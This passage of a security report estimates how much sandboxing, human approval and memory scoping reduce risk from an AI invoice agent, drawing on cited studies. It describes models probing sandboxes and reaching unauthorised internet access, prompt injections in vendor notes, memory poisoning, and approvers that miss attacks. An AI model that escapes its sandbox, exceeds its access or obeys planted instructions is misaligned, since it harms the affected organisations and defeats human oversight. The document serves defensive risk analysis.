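Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that led to unauthorised access, or about one in 23,500. That rate doesn't measure how well the sandbox works, because it includes runs in which the model never looked for internet access and so never tested the sandbox. Anthropic doesn't report how many runs did test it. If the model looked for access in only 12 runs, it got through in half of them, whereas 6,000 such runs would put the rate at one in a thousand.

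Even knowing the number of attempts wouldn't be enough to estimate how much sandboxing reduces exposure, because the review has no matching set of runs with the sandbox deliberately removed. Such records may also be missing some incidents, since the two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, use driverless cars to show that raw counts can be misleading. In California road tests between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo's cars left autonomous mode 224 times and Zoox's 58 times. But Zoox's rate per thousand miles was 0.593, about seven times as high as Waymo's 0.083. Incident reports about AI agents rarely include a comparable measure of use, such as hours worked or tools used, so Pan, Hong and Xie use the reports to classify causes and decline to calculate rates.

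OpenAI does report one comparison. After the incident, it measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. This reduction belongs in the likelihood term of the risk formula, because it affects how often an agent attacks its sandbox but doesn't fix vulnerabilities in the sandbox itself.

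The task also affects how likely an agent is to test its limits. OpenAI's test included tasks that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on their message board. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to probe their surroundings. An invoice agent with a short, achievable job may seldom test its limits, but one that can't open a supplier's file and has all night to keep trying could do so more often.

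### What range the evidence supports

| Threat | Range for sandboxing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected code execution | About 0.95 to 1 for fixed attacks in a well-configured container; no range for a capable agent trying to escape | He and colleagues' 95 tasks, with an old model |
| Harmful external action | None | It depends on the route: 0 for an email tool outside the sandbox, and 1 by design for a script's own connections if it truly has no network |
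| Memory poisoning | None | 0 if the notes lie outside the sandbox; Gore left this threat out of his tests |

This evidence neither confirms nor refutes the company's 0.80 rating for the sandbox against malicious scripts, but the company can calculate how much its total residual risk depends on that rating. If the rating were 0.95 and the others stayed the same, the total would fall from 2.16 points per invoice to about 1.78. If a configuration error left the sandbox with no effect, its 0.20 rating against external actions would also drop to zero, and the total would rise to about 4.48. Malicious scripts would then be the largest remaining risk, at 2.50 points.

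Those totals differ mostly because of whether the sandbox is working, which is much easier to check than its exact rating. Before each run, the company can have a harmless script try to open a forbidden file and contact an outside address. The script should also try every permitted service, since the direct route was closed at OpenAI.

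## How much does human approval reduce exposure?

The invoice company rated human approval at 0.70 against harmful external actions, far higher than its other controls for that threat. In controlled studies from 2026, people refused from 14% to 76% of the harmful actions they were shown. The rate depended on what the request showed and probably on how many harmless requests surrounded it. Approval can't stop an action that never produces a request, so its effectiveness is lower than the refusal rate.

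### Four steps to a refusal

Approval stops a harmful email only if the email triggers a request, the clerk sees enough to judge it, the clerk refuses it, and the refusal holds. Approval's effectiveness is the product of four shares:

ε = share that triggers a request × share the clerk can judge × share of those the clerk refuses × share of refusals that hold

Suppose 90% of harmful emails trigger a request. The clerk can judge 80% of those requests and refuses 75% of the ones they can judge, so they refuse 60% of the harmful requests. If every refusal holds, the effectiveness ε is 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54. The email's residual risk at High is then 4.32 × 0.46 = 1.99, just under the ceiling of 2 in the earlier example. If one refusal in 20 fails to hold, ε drops to 0.51 and the risk rises to 2.10, above the ceiling.

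The first step fails when the runtime doesn't recognise that an action needs approval. Tripathi and colleagues measured only this step, in tests where the runtime sent 121 unsafe actions to a person. They also show that the chance of allowing an unsafe action is at most the chance that the runtime misreads the situation plus the chance that it decides wrongly after reading it correctly. Their proofs cover only the second of these.

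Sometimes the harm comes before the agent asks for approval, so approval has zero effectiveness however careful the user is. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three vulnerabilities in Claude Code, its programming agent, that let an attacker's code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer opened a downloaded project, and Claude Code ran a command from the project's settings file before asking whether the developer trusted the folder.

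Users also turn off permission requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. If harmful actions are spread evenly across sessions, at most 75% of those actions can trigger a request.

The second step fails when the request leaves out what makes the action harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the invoice agent. A user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a clerk who sees only the request has no reason to refuse.

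A refusal may not prevent an action, because the agent can ask again or find another route. If a reviewer judges each request independently and refuses 60% of the time, an agent that asks three times will get approval at least once 78% of the time. An agent might also change an action after a person approves it. Hossain and colleagues' design ties each approval to the exact tool, file and recipient, and checks again if any of them changes.

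### What a high approval rate shows

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission requests, and the company's August 2026 figure was 97%. Most requests are harmless and a good reviewer should approve those, so the high rates don't by themselves show that few users read the requests.

Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful. A reviewer who refuses all 10, along with 20 harmless ones, has an approval rate of 97%. Another reviewer who refuses 30 requests at random has the same approval rate but catches only 3% of the harmful ones on average. The refusal rate combines two unknowns:

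Refusal rate = h × d + (1 − h) × f

Here h is the share of requests that are harmful, d is the share of harmful requests the reviewer refuses (the detection rate), and f is the share of harmless requests the reviewer refuses. The overall refusal rate and h give only an upper limit on d. If 10% of requests were harmful, a reviewer who refused 3% of all requests could have caught at most 30% of the harmful ones.

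A reviewer who approves 93% of requests can still be fairly useful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who had to approve every action refused 60% of the actions that went beyond the task and 6% of those the task required. If 10 of 1,000 requests were harmful, reviewers with these refusal rates would catch 6 and refuse about 58 harmless ones, for an approval rate of 93.6%. To tell them apart from people who approve requests without checking them, someone has to plant harmful requests and count the refusals.

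### What people do with planted requests

Anthropic tested human approval with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each coding session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 16%. If 90% of harmful actions trigger a request and users refuse at this rate, approval would stop about 12% of harmful actions.

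The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing manual approval with its own automated approver. Still, with over a thousand testers, chance can't explain such a low rate.

Yan's participants did much better. In that study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who approved each action separately blocked 59.6% of those seven on average, but the rate varied widely between actions. About 79% refused to let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, while only 12% refused an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Many people would be glad of that call, so approving it isn't the same kind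 of mistake as approving a dangerous command.

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the contents of the request matter. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them malicious, and showed each group of 20 a different version of the approval screen.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
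| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging that information around the combined effect, such as "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows", reduced unsafe approvals by another 8 points. This further reduction is uncertain, because the adjusted 95% interval runs from about 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, the new arrangement made no difference, and both groups approved 7 of 30 harmful requests.

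People caught harmful actions most often in the study where half the requests were malicious, and least often in Anthropic's study, where a whole session contained only one dangerous command. Those commands were meant to be obvious, so their rarity is a likely reason for the low rate, though the studies also differed in their participants, tasks and stakes. The invoice clerk's queue is more like Anthropic's study, since nearly every email in it is legitimate.

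The company's rating of 0.70 looks optimistic. If 90% of harmful emails trigger a request, clerks would have to refuse 78% of those requests to reach that rating, slightly more than the best group in any of these studies refused. If they refused 13.6%, the email's residual risk would be about 3.79, nearly three times the 1.30 the company calculated.

### Fatigue, time and misplaced trust

Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more approval requests. Part of this drop may come from differences between testers, because those who click through requests fastest also reach 50 soonest. But Anthropic saw the same pattern among its users, and reports that approval fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch.

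Approval's effectiveness therefore varies. Suppose the clerk refuses 60% of the harmful emails among the first 50 requests of the day and 20% after that. With 200 requests a day and harmful emails spread evenly among them, the clerk refuses 30% overall. If 90% of harmful emails trigger a request, effectiveness is 0.27, half the earlier 0.54. For an attacker whose email always arrives after the first 50 requests, it is 0.18.

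An attacker could also create the workload, for example with an invoice that makes the agent send 150 harmless queries for approval before the fraudulent one. This is the overwhelmed-approver threat on Tripathi and colleagues' list. Their formula can't represent this effect with a single rating for approval, because the rating stays the same regardless of how many requests came before, so the company would need separate ratings for short and long queues.

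Careful review also takes time that the clerk may not have. The median decision took 33 seconds with Hossain and colleagues' most informative screen, so 200 requests would take about 1 hour and 50 minutes. With the short description, they would take 54 minutes. A clerk with only an hour for approvals will probably read less of each request, whatever the screen shows.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or similar concerns approved actions this way more often. This may be because heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, but the result gives little reason to expect that warnings alone will make reviewers more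 careful. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said that how closely they monitor an agent depends on how risky it seems, how much they trust it, how much time they have and how tired they are.

People can trust an agent too much when its work looks right. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that produced correct work, visible failures or hidden defects. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the problem, and others found evidence of it but misread it. The participants were checking finished work, not approving actions, but a clerk approving a payment could make the same mistake by checking the spelling of the supplier's name and not the account number.

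Supervising an agent can still help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people did eight tasks alone and supervised an agent on eight others. Letting a recording of the agent's work continue counted as approval. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, fewer people fell for manipulative web pages when supervising, but their attention narrowed and the work took more mental effort.

Approval offers almost no protection if the attacker has already fooled the reviewer. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee and persuaded them to give Claude Code a malicious prompt. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeats. The employee thought the task was legitimate, so asking them for approval would probably have added little protection.

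### Asking less often

One way to reduce reviewer fatigue is to ask for approval only of consequential actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited supply that routine requests use up. A system that refers five actions a day to a person may therefore be safer than one that refers 500. The paper's results come from modelling, not tests on people.

In the clerk example, which uses invented numbers, suppose the company cuts the 200 daily requests to the 50 that seem most consequential, and this lowers the share of harmful emails that trigger a request from 90% to 80%. Effectiveness still rises from 0.27 to 0.48, because the clerk now reads every request while alert. The shorter queue would be worse only if fewer than 45% of harmful emails triggered a request.

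Yan's study suggests that sending people fewer approval requests isn't enough to make them stricter. For a second group, a model let eight of the 18 actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the task. People in this group approved those seven 46% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. However, the whole study took only about 11 minutes, which is hardly long enough for fatigue to build up.

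A third group set rules in advance for four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something. For each category, they chose whether the assistant could act, had to ask, or could never act. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Approval requests fell from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, mostly because they approved the rest when the assistant asked. A "never" rule would have stopped those actions without relying on anyone's attention.

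A sandbox can remove the need for human approval of many low-risk actions. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84% in internal use, because commands inside the boundary could run without asking. The same cut would reduce 200 requests to 32. The invoice company would probably see a smaller reduction, since its emails leave the sandbox and still need approval. The remaining requests are also riskier, so a careless approval does more damage.

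With the sandbox in place, reviewing scripts reduces exposure by only 0.50 points. If one person reviews both scripts and emails, dropping the script review would give them more attention for the emails. That would offset the lost 0.50 points if it raised approval's effectiveness against harmful emails by about 0.12.

Batching requests is another option. The clerk could review the day's emails as one list, with any changes to bank accounts at the top. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, so they evidently read plans more closely. But many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, and approving a plan protects the user only if the runtime then keeps the agent to it. None of the studies above tested whether batching helps people catch harm.

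The reviewer also has to understand the request. Anthropic relies on approval in Claude Code partly because most of that product's users are developers who can read system commands. A typical user of Cowork, its agent for office work, can't judge such commands, so Anthropic puts a fixed boundary around that agent. The invoice clerk couldn't judge a line of code either, but could check the plain statement "This changes the account into which we pay the supplier."

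### Automated approvers

Claude Code's auto mode gives most of these decisions to another model. This approver reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the documents the agent has read. The agent therefore can't persuade it to make a bad decision, and instructions hidden in an invoice don't reach it directly. A quick first check flags doubtful actions, and a slower second check reconsiders them. In Anthropic's tests, the second check cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of harmful actions missed from 6.6% to 17% in one set of real cases.

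Other automated approvers rely on more than the text of the request. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files were used to make others, so it can recognise that report.csv contains raw invoice rows. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, which first runs each command in a sandbox that can be restored to its earlier state. A separate approver then examines what the command did, and the system keeps or reverses the changes. This catches harm hidden in a program that the command starts, but would be less useful for an email, which can't be reversed once sent.

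| Approver | Test | Harm missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, early test | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's instructions | 17% | 0.4% of 10,000 real actions |
| Auto mode, early test | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Same test as above |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | The dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues' monitor | 120 violations and 120 harmless cases | 6%, with another 5% undecided | 4%, with another 2% undecided |
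| Caper | Two sets of dangerous tasks | Harmful outcomes in 6.7% and 7.8% of tasks | 1.0% of safe versions of one set |

These figures aren't directly comparable. Caper's figures cover harmful outcomes, which also depend on whether the agent tried anything harmful. The 17% comes from so few cases that its 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Attackers can also look for an approver's weak points. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks. After Anthropic strengthened it in response, auto mode's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

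Two tests compared results with and without an automated approver. Hossain and colleagues' monitor reduced the harmful runs of two small, older models from 52 to 6 and from 58 to 7, out of 120 each, for an effectiveness of about 0.88. It also stopped each model from completing four harmless runs. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, prompt injections succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's own automated reviewer, for an effectiveness of 0.69. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Claude without it, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop.

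Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

An automated approver that misses 11% of dangerous commands is much better than testers who miss 86%, but Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the approver correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history. The person who made the request is better placed to know what they meant, so Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the undecided cases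 to a person, with a note of the missing evidence.

Asking people to check everything an automated approver allows seems much less useful. In Anthropic's study, auto mode allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those, so adding their review would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943.

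## How much does memory scoping reduce exposure?

The invoice company relies mainly on memory scoping, rated at 0.75, to protect against memory poisoning. Published experiments give little support for that figure. Scoping can almost completely prevent one user's notes from reaching another user if the software enforces it everywhere. It protects much less against a false note that comes from an invoice the agent has to read.

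### Five kinds of limit

| Limit | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| User | Notes saved for one clerk don't load for another |
| Session | Monday's notes aren't available on Tuesday |
| Purpose | Notes saved for checking invoices don't load when the agent drafts a negotiating email |
| Data class | The agent may store payment terms but not bank details |
| Retention time | The runtime deletes each note after 30 days |

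Sessions in a memory product don't always limit what an agent can retrieve. *Memanto* (2026) describes a system that groups an agent's notes into six-hour sessions but lets the agent retrieve notes from any earlier session. Tripathi and colleagues' sample settings for the High profile do limit retrieval, by turning off memory across sessions.

### The read and write conditions

Tripathi and colleagues combine most of these limits into two tests, one for loading a stored item and one for saving a new note. A test is passed only if every condition in its column holds.

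| Property | To load an item | To save a note |
|---|---|---|
| Data class | No more confidential than the profile allows | The same |
| User | The user is on the item's access list | The user owns the note |
| Scope | Overlaps the agent's permitted scope | Lies entirely within that scope |
| Purpose | The profile allows the purpose of the request | No condition |
| Retention | No condition | Expires within the profile's limit |
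| Content | No condition | The cleaning step would leave the text unchanged |

Suppose an agent is handling an invoice from supplier A for a clerk, and may store internal information about that supplier for up to 30 days. It proposes the note "Supplier A bills in euros". The runtime saves the note because it is classed as internal, belongs to the clerk, concerns only supplier A, expires in 30 days and needs no cleaning. The agent then proposes "All suppliers accept payment after 60 days", with the same owner, class and expiry date. The runtime refuses this note because it covers suppliers outside the agent's scope.

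The two tests leave gaps. A document comparing supplier A's prices with supplier B's overlaps supplier A's scope, so the agent could load it while writing to supplier A. A company worried about leakage might require loaded items to lie entirely within the scope too. The loading test also doesn't check expiry dates, so the retention limit works only if something else deletes old notes on time.

The cleaning condition is listed among the scope rules, but it filters content. This is another reason not to attribute the runtime's 79 interventions in 86 poisoned writes to scoping.

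### Attacks that cross between users

Scoping by user can block both leakage and poisoning when a note has to pass from one user's memory to another's.

MINJA, a poisoning attack published in 2025, depends on that route. The attacker is an ordinary user of a shared agent, and asks it questions that lead it to save misleading records. The agent later retrieves those records for someone else. Chu cites a 98.2% success rate for planting the records. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) reports the original claim that, once the records were planted, the attack succeeded over 70% of the time on most datasets, but objects that the tests largely used idealised conditions. A separate memory for each user would stop the attack whatever its true success rate, because the victim's agent would never load the attacker's records.

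Harm can also spread between users by accident. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, had one user of a shared agent introduce a convention that suited their own work, such as counting "last year" as the past 12 months. When the agent then did a task for another user, that convention changed the result in 57% to 71% of runs, depending on the dataset. On one dataset, 98% of the failures were wrong answers with no error to alert the user.

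Yang and colleagues chose tasks that the agent completed correctly without the convention, so a separate memory for each user should bring the rate close to zero, for an effectiveness of about 1. This figure is inferred from the design of the test, because they didn't run the agent with separate memories. The experiment also used GPT-4o, an older model, and only 34 conventions.

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) summarises MemLeak, the closest thing to a direct test of leakage. When users shared a memory store, the agent retrieved other users' notes. Dividing the store by user, filtering searches by owner, or checking the owner of each retrieved note could prevent this. The users were synthetic, and the summary gives no leakage rates.

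Real products don't always enforce their limits on memory access. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a functioning memory service that divides agents into groups. Searches from outside a group still found its notes in about 44% of attempts, compared with about 86% from inside. If outside searches would succeed as often as inside ones without the filter, then the filter blocked only about 49% of the searches that would otherwise have succeeded.

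An agent without permission to read across groups could also fetch another group's note by its ID number. After the developers closed this gap, all 36 such requests failed, though the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate extends to 9.6%. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) reports that a product called AgentMemory failed a test of isolation between users. According to a later issue report, one of the product's search functions left out the filter.

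Information can also leak through messages between agents. Tripathi and colleagues' delegation rules limit what a second agent may load, but the first agent could still include a confidential note in its request. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) reports a 68.8% leakage rate between agents across 1,000 scenarios. Audits that checked only the final output missed 41.7% of violations.

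### Attacks inside one user's memory

Memory scoping may not block false information that is saved in the same scope where it is later used. If an agent saves a bank account number from the invoice of a fraudster posing as a supplier, that note loads with the real supplier's next bill because the user, purpose and supplier all match. The search for relevant notes doesn't filter it out either, because it ranks notes by similarity without checking whether they are trustworthy (*The Price of Safety*, 2026).

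*Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested attacks that plant a false memory to change a model's later answers or actions. ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts. In broader tests, the whole attack changed a model's answers 41% to 74% of the time when the later request was related to the false memory, but at most 1% of the time when it wasn't. It changed an agent's actions 3% to 66% of the time for related requests and 0% to 5% of the time for unrelated ones.

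*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents that did 91% to 97% of their tasks correctly with clean memories. With poisoned memories and no defence, 55% to 67% of their responses shifted towards the attacker's target. Notes that came from tools or other agents did more harm than notes from the user's own messages. This suggests a higher risk for the invoice agent, whose notes come mostly from documents.

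The company could tie each note to both the invoice's verified sender and the supplier the invoice names. A note from an unknown address then wouldn't load for the real supplier's invoices, so the attack would now have to cross a boundary. This wouldn't help if the fraudster had taken over the supplier's email account.

*ZoneClaw* (2026) similarly keeps observations from untrusted sources apart from the memory that an agent treats as authoritative. One test version kept both stores but copied every observation into the authoritative one. That left the agent's own refusals as the main protection, and they were unreliable. A boundary inside one user's memory therefore depends on a good rule for what may cross it.

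### What a time limit can do

Deleting old notes reduces exposure to false notes, whatever their source. Suppose, for illustration, that a poisoned note has a 5% chance of being used in each session. Over 30 sessions, the chance that it is used at least once is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%. If the runtime deletes the note after seven sessions, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95^7, or about 30%. The time limit alone therefore has an effectiveness of 1 − 0.30/0.79, or about 0.62.

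This assumes that the chance is the same in every session and that use in one session doesn't affect the chance in another. *Hidden in Memory* gives reason to doubt the first assumption. In its tests of agent actions, related requests retrieved the false memory 94% to 98% of the time, and unrelated ones 13% to 18%. If the supplier bills every five sessions, the agent will probably use the false note before the limit takes effect, so the limit's effectiveness is close to zero. If the supplier bills once in the 30 sessions, at a random point, the bill has a 23% chance of falling within the first seven, so the effectiveness is about 0.77.

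Effectiveness also depends on the length of the comparison period. Over 100 sessions, effectiveness in the original example is 0.70, because an undeleted note would almost certainly be used by then.

False notes in an agent's memory don't seem to lose their effect with time. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026), attacks on unprotected agents succeeded 51% to 61% of the time when the note was used zero to eight sessions after it was planted. Limiting memory to seven sessions would have stopped only the attacks with an eight-session delay.

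*Weighted Memory Tree* (2026) comes closer to testing removal. Without the component that folds away and suppresses old memories, poisoned entries persisted completely. But that component does more than enforce a time limit, and over a third of the entries in the test were poisoned.

An attacker can get around a note's time limit by sending another invoice every week to renew the note. The agent could also renew it by accident if it saves a fresh copy after each use. The runtime should therefore count the time limit from the date the information first arrived.

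### Filters and checks are separate controls

Other controls on memory have better evidence, but they don't restrict who can load a note, for what purpose or for how long. Yang and colleagues' sanitiser rewrites each record before saving it, to remove conventions that apply only to one user. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) describes checking facts for consistency before they enter memory. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* uses an origin rule, which records where each piece of information came from and prevents untrusted information from directing consequential actions. It also tests a language model that judges content.

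| Control | What the test measured | Without it | With it | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' sanitiser | Accidental harm in a shared workspace | 57% | 6% | About 0.9 |
| The same sanitiser | Accidental harm with two clinical databases | 71% and 60% | 33% and 41% | About 0.5 and 0.3 |
| *ConsistencyGate* | Contaminated memory by turn 90 | 50% | Under 3% | Over 0.94 |
| Content judge | Data theft through a planted memory | 78.5% | 43.8% | 0.44 |
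| Origin rule | Four published poisoning attacks | 38.2% | 0 of 1,152 | At least about 0.99 |

The sanitiser did worse with the databases because their records included program code. It removed a convention from the text but left the code that applied it, and the agent reused that code.

A company that adds one of these controls should rate it separately, but count it only once if it is also the cleaning step in Tripathi and colleagues' write condition.

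### Replacing the 0.75 rating

None of these experiments runs the same poisoning attacks with and without scoping while keeping everything else the same, so the company has to combine separate estimates to get its rating. Suppose a third of the poisoning attacks that would otherwise succeed need to cross between users or suppliers, and scoping stops them all. The other two-thirds stay inside one supplier's notes, where only the seven-session limit helps, and its effectiveness is 0.62. The combined rating is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.62, or about 0.75.

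That happens to match the company's figure, but it depends on an invented share of attacks and a short time limit. Without the time limit, the rating would be 0.33 and the total residual risk would rise from 2.16 points per invoice to about 2.76. If the attacker always used a matching supplier and renewed the note, the rating would be zero, the total would be about 3.24, and memory poisoning would replace harmful external actions as the largest remaining risk.

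Leakage needs its own row in the calculation. The rating could be close to 1 if the separation between users works, or about 0.5 with a filter like the one in the memory service.

### The cost in lost usefulness

The agent's notes are both useful and risky because they affect later work. In the retention example, shorter retention would also reduce the chance that a true note is used at least once from 79% to 30%, assuming the same 5% chance of use per session. The company could reduce this loss by keeping notes longer once a clerk has confirmed them.

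Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, measured a similar trade-off for leakage. They planted random codes in stored conversations and tried to get a small model, Gemma 3 12B, to reveal them. When the agent could load six pieces of memory instead of one, it answered 66% of questions about the user correctly, up from 46%, but it also revealed about 90% of the codes, up from 47%.

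Storing only key facts worked better. Averaged over different amounts of loaded memory, it cut the share of codes revealed from 73% to 29%, while correct answers fell only from 57% to 52%. It may protect real secrets less well, because a summary can easily drop a random code but would probably keep a supplier's discount.

Dividing notes by subject may preserve more useful information than deleting them. *Mitigating Unintended Memory Use in LLMs via Structured Memory* grouped one user's memories into fixed subject areas without changing their content. This reduced leakage between subjects in six of seven models. Leakage fell in all seven when the groups could change.

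Scoping by user can also prevent an agent from learning from other people's tasks. In one test in *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), agents limited to their own user's history had experience only from websites other than the one in the task, while shared memory usually included experience from that site. But performance fell when the system ranked all users' preferences together, and fewer than two of the ten preferences it retrieved belonged to the current user.

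The invoice company could therefore share notes on how to read each supplier's PDFs while keeping each clerk's preferences separate. Sharing methods is still risky, though. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) compared three places where an attacker can plant content for later use and found reusable skills more vulnerable than memory or session context.

### Tests across restarts, summaries and backups

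A test that ends with the session can miss memory attacks. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* found that agents with low attack success rates in a single interaction were still vulnerable when the attacker planted content in one interaction and triggered it in another. Chu's survey, which covers work up to April 2026, found no benchmark for threats that build up across sessions. *MemSecBench* (2026) has since begun to fill that gap by tracking poisoned memories from storage to harm and repair. Tests also need multiple users, which most memory benchmarks lack, according to *GateMem* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

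*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) measures how often an attack writes a false note and how often a written note affects a later session. For example, if 80% of attacks write a note and half of those notes take effect, 40% of attacks succeed. Measuring the two rates separately helps show whether a drop in successful attacks came from limits on writing notes or on loading them.

To test its own agent, the company could plant a false note and a made-up secret, restart the agent, and then send requests as the same clerk and as a different one. The restart should clear the agent's working memory, which is what it holds for the current session. *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (2026) argues this formally but assumes that the reset works correctly. To protect stored memory, it relies on a separate check before anything is saved.

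Next, the company should have the agent summarise its notes and check that the limits on the original still apply, because a summary can lose them. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a bug in which software extracted a fact from one user's conversation and saved it without an owner, which made it visible throughout the system. The developers caught the bug before it affected outside users. A harmful influence can also survive in a summary that looks clean. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, found that cleaning the original text before summarising it worked much better than cleaning only the summary.

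Deletion needs to be tested separately, because summaries can preserve information after the original text is deleted. In Chen and colleagues' test of 50 cases, the agent revealed 21% of the codes from key-fact summaries both before and after the original text was deleted. Deleting or rewriting the summaries as well reduced this to zero. *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that many systems only make old memories less likely to appear in searches, without deleting them. Tripathi and colleagues' High profile includes this kind of decay, so the company would need to confirm that its time limit removes notes.

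An agent that fails to answer questions about a deleted secret may still have enough clues in memory to work it out. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) hid 456 secrets in long conversations that also contained indirect clues. In a system that stored every message, deleting the messages that stated a secret reduced correct answers from 91–95% to 57–60%. But the same models worked out 96–99% of the secrets when given all the surviving clues. The company should therefore inspect the stored notes as well as question the agent.

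Finally, the company should restore a backup made before the deletion and repeat the requests. Matsuoka warns that a rollback can bring back a dormant instruction. If the runtime deletes a false note on day 7 and the company restores a backup from day 5, the note returns. The runtime therefore has to apply expiry dates and deletions again before the agent restarts. Restoring an older, clean backup may also leave copies of the note elsewhere. In one system that *MemSecBench* tested, memory snapshots didn't include the agent's working files, where a false bank account could remain after the notes were clean.

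## When does multiplying the controls give the wrong answer?

The invoice company could correctly estimate the bypass probabilities of sandboxing, human approval and memory scoping, multiply them, and still get the wrong residual exposure. Multiplying works only if an attack that has beaten one control is as likely as any other attack to beat the next. More attacks get through than the product predicts if the same ones tend to beat several controls, and fewer get through if the controls have different weaknesses.

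### The missing covariance

Suppose testers try the same 100 attacks on two controls separately. Twenty get past the first and 30 get past the second, so the bypass probabilities are 0.20 and 0.30. Multiplying them gives 0.06, which predicts that six attacks would get past both. But the totals don't show how many attacks are in both groups. That number could be anywhere from zero, if the groups don't overlap, to 20, if all 20 are among the 30, so the true probability of joint failure could be anywhere from 0 to 0.20.

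For any two controls with bypass probabilities b₁ and b₂:

Joint failure probability = b₁ × b₂ + covariance

The covariance is positive if the controls tend to fail on the same attacks, negative if they tend to fail on different ones, and zero if they fail independently. If 12 of the 100 attacks beat both controls, the joint failure probability is 0.12 and the covariance is 0.06.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) writes the covariance as the correlation between the two failures times √(b₁(1 − b₁) × b₂(1 − b₂)). The square root is about 0.18 here, so a correlation of only 0.3 would raise the joint failure probability from 0.06 to about 0.115.

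With any number of controls, the joint failure probability can't exceed the smallest bypass probability, because every successful attack has to get past the strongest control. The lower limit is the sum of the bypass probabilities minus (n − 1), where n is the number of controls, or zero if that result is negative. The table shows these limits for the invoice agent's original ratings.

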